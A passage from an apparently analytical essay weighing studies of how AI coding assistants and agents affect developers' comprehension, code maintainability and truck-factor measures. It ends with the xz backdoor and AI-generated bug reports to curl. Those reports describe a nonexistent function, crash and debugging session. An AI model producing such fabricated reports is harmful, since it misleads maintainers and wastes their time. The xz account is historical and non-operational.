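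In later papers, Qiao and colleagues cite the result as showing comparable comprehension with and without AI, and Oertel and colleagues add that developers whom the AI steered had trouble understanding the code. Both descriptions are accurate because they refer to different comparisons. Comprehension scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 for the students with AI and 0.62 for those without, which is practically no difference. Alakmeh and colleagues then sorted the students with AI by how they worked. The eight "AI-steered" students, who tended to hand the AI both the planning and the coding, averaged 0.36, while the other thirteen averaged about 0.75.

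The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the eight AI-steered students were in the group without ChatGPT, so using it during the experiment can't explain their low scores. The researchers also used the comprehension results to sort the students, so it is unsurprising that one group scored badly. Weaker programmers may simply rely on AI more. Still, four of the five AI-steered students with ChatGPT finished the first task, but none of the eight finished the second, which they had to do without it.

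### When an agent makes the edits

In all of these experiments, people helped put the code together, even if they sometimes only pasted it in, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that proposed edits for them to accept or reject. The other group had to write most of the code themselves, because their chatbot couldn't see it and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines.

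The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. They did much worse on twelve questions about their own code, which they answered without being able to look at it, apart from any snippets in the questions:

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
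| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students could get half of the second type of question right by guessing, so the agent group could barely recognise its own code. That might not matter much, since maintainers can look code up, but not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious. However, the last type of question is the closest to what a maintainer has to do, and the groups scored almost the same on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how a website behaves.

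The students then had 20 minutes to add three features, all using the limited chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the other group. The researchers estimate that the more complete code the agent had left them raised their performance on this task by about 18 percentage points, while their weaker understanding lowered it by about 20. This estimate assumes that better understanding caused students to do better, which the experiment couldn't establish because understanding wasn't randomly assigned. If the estimate is right, a good starting point can hide a loss of understanding for a while, at least in a program this small.

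### Which ways of working preserve understanding

The averages hide large differences between people who had the same tool. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants who had the AI assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
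| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI. Those who had the AI write everything were only a few minutes faster and scored far lower. The people with the lowest scores were also the slowest. They kept asking the AI to fix or check their code, so they didn't learn how to solve the problem despite the time they spent on it.

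Qiao and colleagues compared the eight students who understood the code best after using Copilot with the seven who understood it least. On average, students in the stronger group went back 10.8 times to inspect code after writing it, and those in the weaker group 2.3 times. The weaker group spent 24% of the session looking at Copilot's responses, against 8% for the stronger group, so reading an AI's output does not seem to be enough by itself to understand the code. In the experiment with planted errors, participants took longer to find each error if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's lines. Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, and the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. Both averages were below the chatbot group's, which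 was about 84%.

None of this proves that better habits would improve understanding, because people chose how to use the AI, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes about the six patterns, and some of the groups are tiny. Someone who already knows a lot can ask better questions, check more and score higher because of that knowledge alone. To separate the effect of habits from that of ability, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the AI.

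Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students either a tool that made the edits or one that left most of the writing to them. The random assignment makes it fairly convincing that doing more of the writing helps, at least for a while. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a different kind of test, which suggests that AI can even improve learning. In a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. The trial did not measure how well people understood code they had produced, but it is evidence against the idea that AI help always leaves people knowing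 less.

Showing developers how a project is structured may help them understand it less than one would hope. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a coding agent and a live map of the project's parts and their connections, and gave eight others the agent with only a chat window. Both groups completed all three tasks and had similar main comprehension scores, although the developers with the map showed more understanding of how the parts related. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect.

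### How fast developers felt and how fast they were

Developers could slow down where it mattered if they could tell when AI was reducing their understanding, but an earlier trial gives some reason to doubt that they always judge their own work well. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

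The developers used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved too much since then for the slowdown to be evidence about today's agents. METR tried to update the result with a larger trial but reported in February 2026 that it could not get a reliable estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing unaided. The trial therefore probably lost many of the people and tasks that AI helped most, which would make the measured benefit too small. Balepur and colleagues also mention this selection bias. The raw results leaned towards a speed-up, and METR thought the true one was probably larger but couldn't say by how much.

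Researchers who study comprehension also struggle to keep people from using AI. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. They solved this by switching recruitment platforms and checking screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a limited chatbot, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. As fewer developers are willing to work without AI, its effect on their understanding will become harder to measure.

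METR measured time and did not test comprehension, which people may be better at judging. In the experiment with planted errors, participants spent about 20% less time per error for each extra point they gave their own understanding on a five-point scale. In the agent experiment, students' ratings of their understanding also matched their scores reasonably well. They knew they understood less with the agent, but preferred it anyway. But it is harder to notice a difference in one's own case. In the planted-errors experiment, 18 of the 33 people who rated both pieces of code gave them the same rating. Once they knew the purpose of the study, all of them agreed that they generally understood generated code less well. Ten admitted they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self".

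### Teams, large systems and longer periods

Together, these experiments support the second premise for small pieces of code soon after someone has written them, particularly when the person leaves most of the work to the AI. They all tested people working alone in short sessions, and three of the five main experiments used only students. Colleagues can often fill gaps in one another's understanding, but not if they have all skipped the same parts because an agent wrote them. Tests of individuals can't show how often that happens.

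The largest codebase in these experiments had about 250 files, far fewer than the Linux kernel. In a small program, someone can make up for what they don't know by reading for a few minutes, as the participants did with the unseen Java method. A fault in a cloud control system may involve several services that interact only under heavy load, and reading one file might not help much. The effect of AI on understanding could be far larger in such a system, or it could be smaller, because an AI can help people find their way around so much code.

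None of the five experiments retested participants months later or followed a program through a long series of AI-written changes. In Chou and colleagues' experiment, developers made three changes that built on one another, but they all used an agent, so the experiment can't show how much they would have understood without one.

Most of these experiments also used AI well behind what developers had by the end of 2026. Balepur and colleagues' agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and students prompted it about six times in the main task. An agent that works through a long task alone gives its user fewer reasons to look at the code. People also seem to learn a good deal from correcting mistakes, so more capable models could widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that better models will write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to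 understand.

Studies of current agents could record more of what people do. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sets out a method that combines developers' prompts and screen recordings with their later explanations, and scores how well they understand both the solution and the process that led to it. Even a careful study of this kind would measure only the understanding of the person who worked with the AI. The person who has to repair infrastructure software may never have seen the code before, so it also matters how easily a newcomer can work with it.

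## Whether AI-written code is harder for the next person to change

Maintainability is how easily someone other than the author can correct or extend a piece of code. It is a property of the code and is separate from how well people currently understand it. A team can forget how a clearly written program works, while a programmer who has worked on a tangled program for years can understand it thoroughly.

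Comprehension debt takes less work to clear when the code is easy to maintain. Suppose that nobody at the invented cloud company understands its monitoring code any more. A new engineer might work out what it does in an afternoon if the code is well organised and keeps the 30-second wait in one clearly named setting, but could need weeks if the same logic is scattered over a dozen files that each handle errors differently. The third premise, that lost understanding is hard to recover from the code, therefore depends partly on what kind of code AI writes.

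Measures of the code can't replace measures of what people know. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that researchers can tell whether developers understand a system only by testing what they can do with it. Researchers can test code in a similarly direct way, by having someone change it and seeing how well they do. Two experiments have done this, with different results.

### People extending code written with an AI assistant

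Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a two-phase trial with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They registered their plan and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to fit the results. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about 2,500 lines long. They produced 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions without using AI. Random assignment gave 40 of them code written with AI and 35 code written without it.

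| Result for the second developer | Code written with AI | Code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Average code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
| Average rating of own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For time, the p-value was 0.56, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster on the AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower.

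Borg and colleagues also did a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect and updates it with the data. They estimated that people took 12.6% less time to extend code that a habitual AI user had written with AI. The 95% interval was again wide, from 45.8% less time to 32.7% more. The estimated probability of any speed-up was 76% under a neutral starting assumption but less than 40% under a pessimistic one. Because the results depend so much on the starting assumption, the trial doesn't show which kind of code was faster to extend. The quality score was more consistent, but the estimated advantage for habitual users' AI-assisted code was only 0.10 points on a ten-point scale.

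Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase of their trial to detect a medium-sized effect, but they had 75, which was enough to reliably detect only a large one. About half of all the participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The analysis includes only solutions that passed the acceptance tests, so it leaves out anyone who gave up. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a solution. Many of the rest were probably busy volunteers, but some may have found the code too confusing.

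The two kinds of code caused somewhat different problems. Of the 40 developers who extended AI-assisted code, 22 made an already complicated method worse, compared with 11 of the 35 who extended code written without AI. But 8 of the 40 removed a complicated method altogether, compared with 3 of the 35. Developers who extended code written without AI more often passed long lists of simple values between methods. Overall, neither kind of code was clearly tidier.

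The trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and the most popular tools were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. A few participants let the AI do most of the work, but Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The lead author works for CodeScene, the company that makes the quality score, but the main result, completion time, doesn't depend on that score. The trial is reasonable evidence that code written with assistants of that period was not dramatically harder for people to extend, though it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

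### Agents extending code written by agents

*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that follow-up tasks failed 1 to 13 percentage points more often on agent-written code than on human-written code. A longer paper, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026), uses the same design and four models and appears to be a full account of the same experiment.

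Patel and colleagues started from 1,377 tasks in four existing benchmarks. Each consists of a real software project, a description of a change that it needs, and tests that show whether someone has made the change correctly. They prepared and ran each task in three steps:

1. They deleted the bodies of the functions that the change would affect, and had an agent write them again from a description.
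2. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the project's existing tests but still failed the tests for the coming change. At that point, the human and agent versions did the same thing as far as the tests could tell.
3. They had an agent running the same model make the change twice, once on the human version and once on the agent version.

The paper breaks the results down by type of task. Added up over the 406 tasks on which all four models can be compared, they come to:

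| Model | Changes made correctly on human code | Changes made correctly on agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 46% |
| GLM 4.7 | 52% | 43% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 47% |

Three of the models therefore did worse on agent-written code, and GPT-5 did equally well on both. The ICML abstract describes the drop as consistent, but four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the longer paper show no drop. Some results are also based on very few tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark, for example, is a difference of two tasks out of 16. Each model attempted each version only once, so chance could have changed some results. The largest drop, GLM's 13.1 points, is less likely to be due to chance because it comes from a much bigger set of tasks.

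The usual measures of messy code, such as the number of branches and lines, did not explain why the agents failed. Patel and colleagues examined the cases in which an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. The agent was more likely to have succeeded on the human-written version if the agent-written version had changed how the program checked its input or handled errors. For instance, the human-written function might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent-written one carries on with an empty value. Both pass the existing tests, but the next change may rely on the error. An AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such differences, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

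Hidden differences in error handling are particularly worrying in infrastructure software. A function that silently replaces a missing value can pass bad data to other systems, and the engineer who investigates later will find no error where the problem began.

But two features of the design may exaggerate the gap. The tests for the second change came from the original project, where people wrote them to fit the human code. Some agent versions may have failed because they broke an unwritten convention that the tests relied on, rather than because they were harder to work with. The human code also comes from public projects, so the models may have seen it during training, which could have made it easier for them to extend.

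### Why the experiments gave different results

The results may not conflict. Borg and colleagues' interval for time includes a slowdown of almost a third, so people could have been at a similar disadvantage to the agents without the trial detecting it. The outcomes also differed, since the trial timed developers who eventually succeeded, while Patel and colleagues counted how often agents failed.

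If there is a real difference, supervision could be one reason for it. The people in the first phase of the trial could read the AI's suggestions and reject them. One developer with 30 years' experience, who hadn't used Java for 15 years, kept telling the AI to do better and compared it to an experienced but lazy partner who sometimes gave "hacky answers". In the other experiment, nobody reviewed the agents' code, so it went forward if it passed the tests, even if a competent reviewer would have sent it back.

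The other important difference is that a person made the later changes in the trial, while an AI agent made them in the experiment by Patel and colleagues. A person might notice a strange piece of error handling and ask about it, while an agent builds on it. But an agent might also get through a thousand lines of dull, repetitive code that a person would struggle to follow. The agent experiment therefore can't show how hard agent-written code is for people to change. Patel and colleagues considered adding human successors, but decided they couldn't feasibly recruit enough developers.

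An agent is still a realistic choice of successor, because agents increasingly do this kind of maintenance. But the argument about infrastructure is mainly about people who have to take over code that an agent wrote without close supervision, perhaps because another agent has failed to fix it. Neither experiment covers that case. The experiments also used older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 from 2025, and none from the second half of 2026. GPT-5's result suggests that agents don't inevitably write less maintainable code than people, so newer models could do better. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) supports this with data from real projects, finding that five coding agents differ more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and upkeep.

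### Projects that adopted Cursor

Studies of real repositories cover longer periods and larger programs than the experiments, but they measure maintainability only indirectly. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed over the same months. This removes the effect of trends common to both groups, provided that they would have developed in the same way without Cursor.

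The adopting projects added several times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%, and a measure of complexity that goes up with branches and nesting rose by 41.6%. The amount of duplicated code didn't change significantly.

Much of the rise in warnings and complexity happened because the projects had more code. In models that accounted more closely for each codebase's growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to about 9%. This smaller figure is more relevant to maintainability. A bigger program takes longer to learn whoever wrote it, but the 9% suggests that the code was also slightly more convoluted than in a comparable project.

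The estimates measure the effect of adopting Cursor, not of continued use, since a project can add a Cursor file and then stop using the tool. He et al. think many developers did this, which would help explain why the gain in speed was so brief. The effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote most of the code, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused those effects. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study can't compare using AI with not using it. Half the adopting projects had three or fewer contributors, and few of the adopting projects are likely to resemble a kernel or a cloud control system.

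It's also unclear how much harder a program is to change when its complexity rises by 9%. He et al. note that programmers designed complexity measures for human-written code. In the agent experiment, complexity did not predict which follow-up tasks would fail. The Cursor study is good evidence that adopting an AI tool changed the code, but weaker evidence that it made the next developer's job harder.

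### What AI-marked commits add and remove

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked at individual changes. They collected about 302,600 commits that carry a marker from one of five AI tools, from 6,299 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and just after each commit and counted the problems that had appeared or disappeared. Nearly half of the commits date from roughly the first three months of 2026, so the data are newer than the Cursor study's.

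About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine tenths of the problems were code smells, which are signs of poor style or structure that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The commits removed about as many code smells as they introduced (439,817 and 432,748). But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed, and more errors that could make a program fail than they fixed.

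Wheeler reads this as a sign that AI handles surface patterns well but fails where a change requires a theory of the program, in Naur's sense. That is possible, but Liu and colleagues had no human-written commits to compare with. They deliberately left them out because unmarked AI use would have contaminated any supposedly human sample. Programs tend to gain security problems as they grow, whoever writes them, so human-written commits might have shown a similar ratio. All 28,931 errors also came from 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 each, so the total is a poor guide to a typical AI-marked commit.

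The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the problems. The share was about the same for problems less than three months old and those more than nine months old, which suggests developers usually remove a problem early or leave it for a long time. However, a problem also counts as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the file, so not every disappearance was a deliberate repair.

The most common single problem was code that handles every possible error the same way, often without recording what went wrong. Liu and colleagues found 41,374 examples. In one, a function that Claude Code wrote for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, ignored any failure to load a file. The project fixed it within hours. Similar silent error handling caused some of the agents' failures in the experiment by Patel and colleagues, so two studies with very different methods found the same weakness,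 although people write code like this too.

### Larger changes and unreviewed merges

The widest data on private companies come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) by Faros, which sells a platform for measuring software development. The report covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, up to March 2026. It compares the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most.

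| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Lines deleted relative to lines added | +861% |

The rise in unreviewed merges matters most for comprehension, but 31.3% is a relative increase, and Faros does not give the starting level. If 10% of pull requests had merged without review before, about 13% would now. The figure may also understate how much human reading has declined, because Faros counts a review by an AI agent as a review, and the share of pull requests reviewed by agents rose from zero in its earlier data to a quarter.

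The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If incidents per month rose by 58% while incidents per pull request more than tripled in the same teams, those teams must have merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before. Yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16% more. The averages may cover different teams, or a few extreme cases may dominate one of them. The monthly figure is safer to use, and it is still a large increase.

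Even that figure doesn't show that AI caused the incidents. Faros had no comparison group, and over two years a company may also have gained customers, reorganised its teams or become better at recording failures. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so anything that stayed the same is missing. Larger pull requests might explain much of the rise in incidents per request, and Faros plans to check this. Faros also has an interest in the results, since it uses the report in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to present itself as "a primary source" on the effects of AI on software delivery.

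Faros is more cautious about the most dramatic number, the 861% rise in deleted lines relative to added ones. It suggests that developers may be replacing AI-written code that didn't work, clearing out old systems they hadn't had time to remove, or improving code sooner than they used to, but acknowledges that it can't distinguish these explanations with its data. The first would mean wasted work, while the second could make a company's software much easier to maintain, so the number is almost no evidence about maintainability until someone finds out which lines the developers deleted.

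### Who goes back to the code

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that over about six months, developers changed agent-written files less often than human-written ones, and their changes were smaller. Having to fix the agent-written files unusually often would have been a simpler sign of trouble. The most common changes to agent-written files added features, while changes to human-written files were more often bug fixes and documentation.

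This could mean that the agents' code was sound. It could also mean that few people used it, or that developers found it hard to understand and left it alone, and the study can't rule out either. The last possibility would fit the accounts of developers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust. People did about 83% of the maintenance on the agent-written files and agents did the rest, so in these projects the next change to an agent's code usually came from a person.

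On this evidence, the third premise is weaker than the second. No study has shown that people find AI-written code much harder to change than other code, and the one trial that tested this directly found no difference. A team that has lost track of an ordinary web application can probably recover what the code does by reading it. This is less certain for infrastructure software, because nobody has run such a trial on a large system written by an agent, or had people diagnose a fault in one. Even if the code is clear, an engineer can't learn from it alone why the cloud company's system waits 30 seconds.

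## How few people understand the code that others depend on

The quickest way to find out why the cloud company's system waits 30 seconds is to ask whoever chose the number, if that person is still around. The fourth premise is that few people have such knowledge. People worried about this long before AI wrote code. In 1994, a US government employee asked on the Python programming language's mailing list whether Python would survive if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story and offers a way to quantify the risk.

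### The truck factor

The truck factor, also called the bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of a project's code with no one who knows it. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them. Avelino and colleagues estimate it from a project's history in Git, the program that most projects use to record changes. They decide who counts as an author of each file, then work out how many authors would have to leave before most files had none.

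For each developer and each file, they calculate a degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

- FA, for first authorship, is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if someone else did.
- DL, for deliveries, is the number of changes the developer has made to the file.
- AC, for acceptances, is the number of changes that everyone else has made to it.

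The weights come from earlier research on other software. Creating a file adds as much to the score as about seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one matters less than the one before because of the logarithm (ln). A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file. A file can therefore have several authors.

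The second part is a loop:

1. Work out what share of the files still have at least one author.
2. If the share is below half, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the developer who is an author of the most files, add one to the truck factor and go back to step 1.

Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub. It was 1 in 45 of them and 2 in another 42, so about two thirds of the projects depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57, even without its device drivers. The result can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of contributed installation recipes and 2 without them.

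The researchers then surveyed the projects' developers and got usable answers from 62 projects. In 49, the developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. But developers of only 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would cause trouble. Those of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else would take over. One app already had almost no activity left after GitHub, which employed its only main author, stopped maintaining it. Two other projects had lost their only main author and continued under new people. A low truck factor is therefore a warning that a project may stall, though some projects recover.

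These figures are ten years old, and later counts use different definitions. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) gives a project a bus factor of 1 if one author made 80% of its commits. The highest values are for libraries used in Linux desktop software, such as gdk-pixbuf with 212 and Qt with 165. These values can't be compared with the earlier figures, because it usually takes more people to account for 80% of the commits than for half of the files.

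Having few experts is a problem only when there is a lot to know about the code. For example, the package is-number checks whether a value is a number. According to *Towards Sustainable and Secure Reuse in Dependency Supply Chains* (2025), it had 25.7 million users on GitHub but only four contributors, and nobody had updated it for six years. Any competent JavaScript programmer could learn all there is to know about it in a few minutes.

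curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, has an estimated thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, servers and almost everything else that goes online. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had made 20,000 of its 37,604 recorded commits (53%) by January 2026, according to *My first 20,000 curl commits* (Stenberg, 2026). *The 2026 curl team* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Stefan Eissing, who first contributed only five years ago, now has his name on more lines of the production code than anyone else. A core team of six judges security reports and makes the project's decisions, and 1,545 people have contributed at least one commit. Each of these counts gives a different answer to how many people curl can't do without, even though people wrote nearly all of its code.

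### Ten files and an unread rewrite

An invented project with ten files shows what happens to the truck factor when an agent writes the code. Developer A wrote files 1 to 5. Developer B wrote files 6 and 7 and contributed enough to files 4 and 5 to count as an author of those too. Developer C wrote files 8 to 10. If A leaves, seven files still have an author. If B also leaves, only C's three files do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 2.

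D now has a coding agent rewrite files 1 to 6 and merges the result without reading it. A and B still count as authors, and now D does too. The loop removes D first, because D has six files. All ten files still have an author after that. Removing A then leaves seven files with an author, and removing B leaves three. The truck factor has gone up from 2 to 3, although nobody understands any more of the project than before.

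D can't get this credit with a single commit per file. One commit to somebody else's file adds 0.164 to D's score, but one earlier change by another person subtracts 0.223, which leaves D below the minimum. If A, B and C have each made five changes to each of their files, D needs about as many. With five commits to file 1, D scores 3.54, which is 76% of A's top score of 4.64 and just enough to qualify. An agent can easily reach this score by splitting a rewrite into five commits.

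The truck factor falls to 1 if the agent instead replaces the six old files with new ones, as it would when translating them into another language. After one commit, D counts as the creator and only author of all six, so if D leaves, only four files still have an author. The same unread work can therefore raise or lower the truck factor, depending on how the agent saved the files.

Neither number measures what people know. If the rewrite changed files 1 to 6 so much that A and B no longer understand them, people understand only four of the ten files. A truck factor based on knowledge would be 0, because the project is already in the state the measure is supposed to warn about.

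### Wheeler's case against authorship measures

Wheeler argued in June 2026 that problems like this invalidate the truck factor and every related measure for code that AI wrote. These measures all assume that people who have written a piece of code probably understand it, which Wheeler calls the authorship inference. This used to be a fair assumption, because it is hard to write anything complicated without understanding it at least for a while. Some developers pasted in snippets or forgot their own work, but they were exceptions.

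When an agent writes the code, the person only has to merge it. The history looks the same whether that person studied the code for a day, skimmed it or never opened it. Wheeler claims only that the authorship record can no longer show how well people understand AI-written code, not that they always understand it badly. The measures still work as well as before for code written by people.

Wheeler rejects attempts to fix the measures by giving more weight to thoroughly reviewed commits, subtracting the lines an agent wrote, or ignoring merges that happened too fast for anyone to have read the code. Wheeler's objection is that all such fixes reweight a record that doesn't show who understands the code. A developer might know a module thoroughly without ever having changed it, and another might have merged all of it without understanding any of it.

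Developers suggested to Avelino and colleagues that the formula count only the past year's changes, because it credits founders long after they have moved on. This suggestion supports Wheeler here, since it would make the result worse in the ten-file project, where D's unread rewrite is the most recent work.

But Wheeler's conclusion is too strong. A file's listed author may understand all of it or none of it, but being listed can still make understanding more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of a file's listed authors used to understand it, compared with 10% of other developers. If AI reduces the 80% to 40%, the authors are still four times as likely as other developers to understand the file, and an engineer who needs help at night should still call them first. Authorship stops being a useful guide only when authors know no more about the file than their colleagues. Wheeler asserts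 that authorship no longer indicates understanding, but has no data on this and presents the cited studies as corroboration rather than proof.

The experiments on comprehension suggest that the connection depends on how people use AI. People who had made code with an AI chat still understood it better than code they had never seen, but students who let an agent do the editing could barely recognise their own code. Someone like D, who never looked at the code, would presumably do no better than a stranger. The history doesn't show how each person used AI, so as agents take over more of the work, a name in it becomes weaker evidence that the person understands the code.

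Review records could help more than Wheeler allows. Wheeler wants to replace authorship with evidence of what people can do, such as predicting how a system will behave in a new situation, finding the right place for a change or explaining why a design is the way it is. A review in which an engineer objects that a shorter wait would replace healthy servers is evidence of that kind, and so is a record of who diagnosed the last three outages. Wheeler's objection applies to records that show only who clicked "approve" and how long it took, and it will apply to written discussion too if developers start pasting an AI's answers to reviewers' questions. Stenberg thinks this already happens at curl. In the 24 October 2026 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, he wrote that many people submit long AI-generated explanations with their changes, and that he suspects some do it because they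 don't understand the change their agent made.

A direct test of understanding would avoid this, but Wheeler admits that people could prepare for a test without understanding the system, and that nobody knows how to continuously test a whole team on a large codebase.

### How Wheeler could be wrong

Wheeler predicts that among systems with a lot of AI-written code, a direct measure of a team's understanding will predict how well it deals with new kinds of incident, but the truck factor will not. Systems that look safe because many people are listed as authors, but that few people understand, should take longer to repair, and more of the first attempted fixes should fail. Wheeler's argument is wrong if the truck factor still predicts these outcomes as well as it did before AI.

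Wheeler thinks nobody can run this experiment yet, because the direct measure doesn't exist. But half of it needs only truck factors and incident records, which any large software company has. The phrase "as well as it did before" is a more serious problem, because the truck factor may never have predicted repair times. Avelino and colleagues checked their estimates against developers' opinions, not incidents, and Wheeler cites no study in which the truck factor predicted repair times. If it never did, researchers would learn little about AI by finding that it doesn't now. They would first have to test it on systems that people wrote, and they will find fewer of those every year.

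### The xz backdoor

In 2024, a widely used library came close to disaster because it had a single, exhausted maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of data compression tools whose library, liblzma, is part of almost every Linux distribution. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year, several other accounts, which in hindsight look like part of the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to let someone else take charge. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and later took over the releases.

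In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor in its library, liblzma. On some distributions, liblzma is loaded indirectly by SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Whoever held a particular secret key could have run commands through SSH on affected servers. Most of the malicious code was disguised as test data. Part of the script that activated it was in the release files but not in the public repository, so even someone who read every commit would have missed that part.

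Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in liblzma by accident. While running performance tests, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then, the compromised versions had reached the test and development editions of several distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run.

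AI played no known part in this, and a deliberate attack differs from an unintended fault. The case is still good evidence that few people understand some critical software, since hardly anyone other than Collin was in a position to judge what Jia Tan was doing. It also shows another weakness in counting authors, because XZ Utils would have looked safer once Jia Tan took on half the work and it had two maintainers instead of one.

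Freund's discovery of the xz backdoor partly supports the other side. He did not maintain xz, but he knew how his own machine normally behaved and had the skill to trace an oddity into somebody else's code. So an outsider can sometimes recover enough understanding to deal with a serious problem, even when the code's author is trying to hide it. But nobody can count on the right person noticing a half-second delay.

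### Fake reports, then real ones

The accounts that wore Collin down had to write their own complaints. AI makes it easy for anyone to take up a maintainer's time, usually without any bad intent, and curl has the best public record of the effects. From April 2019 it paid people who reported security flaws, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that these payments would stop on 31 January 2026. By then, many reports described flaws that AI had made up. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one. The faulty function it describes does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugging session that supposedly shows it is made up.

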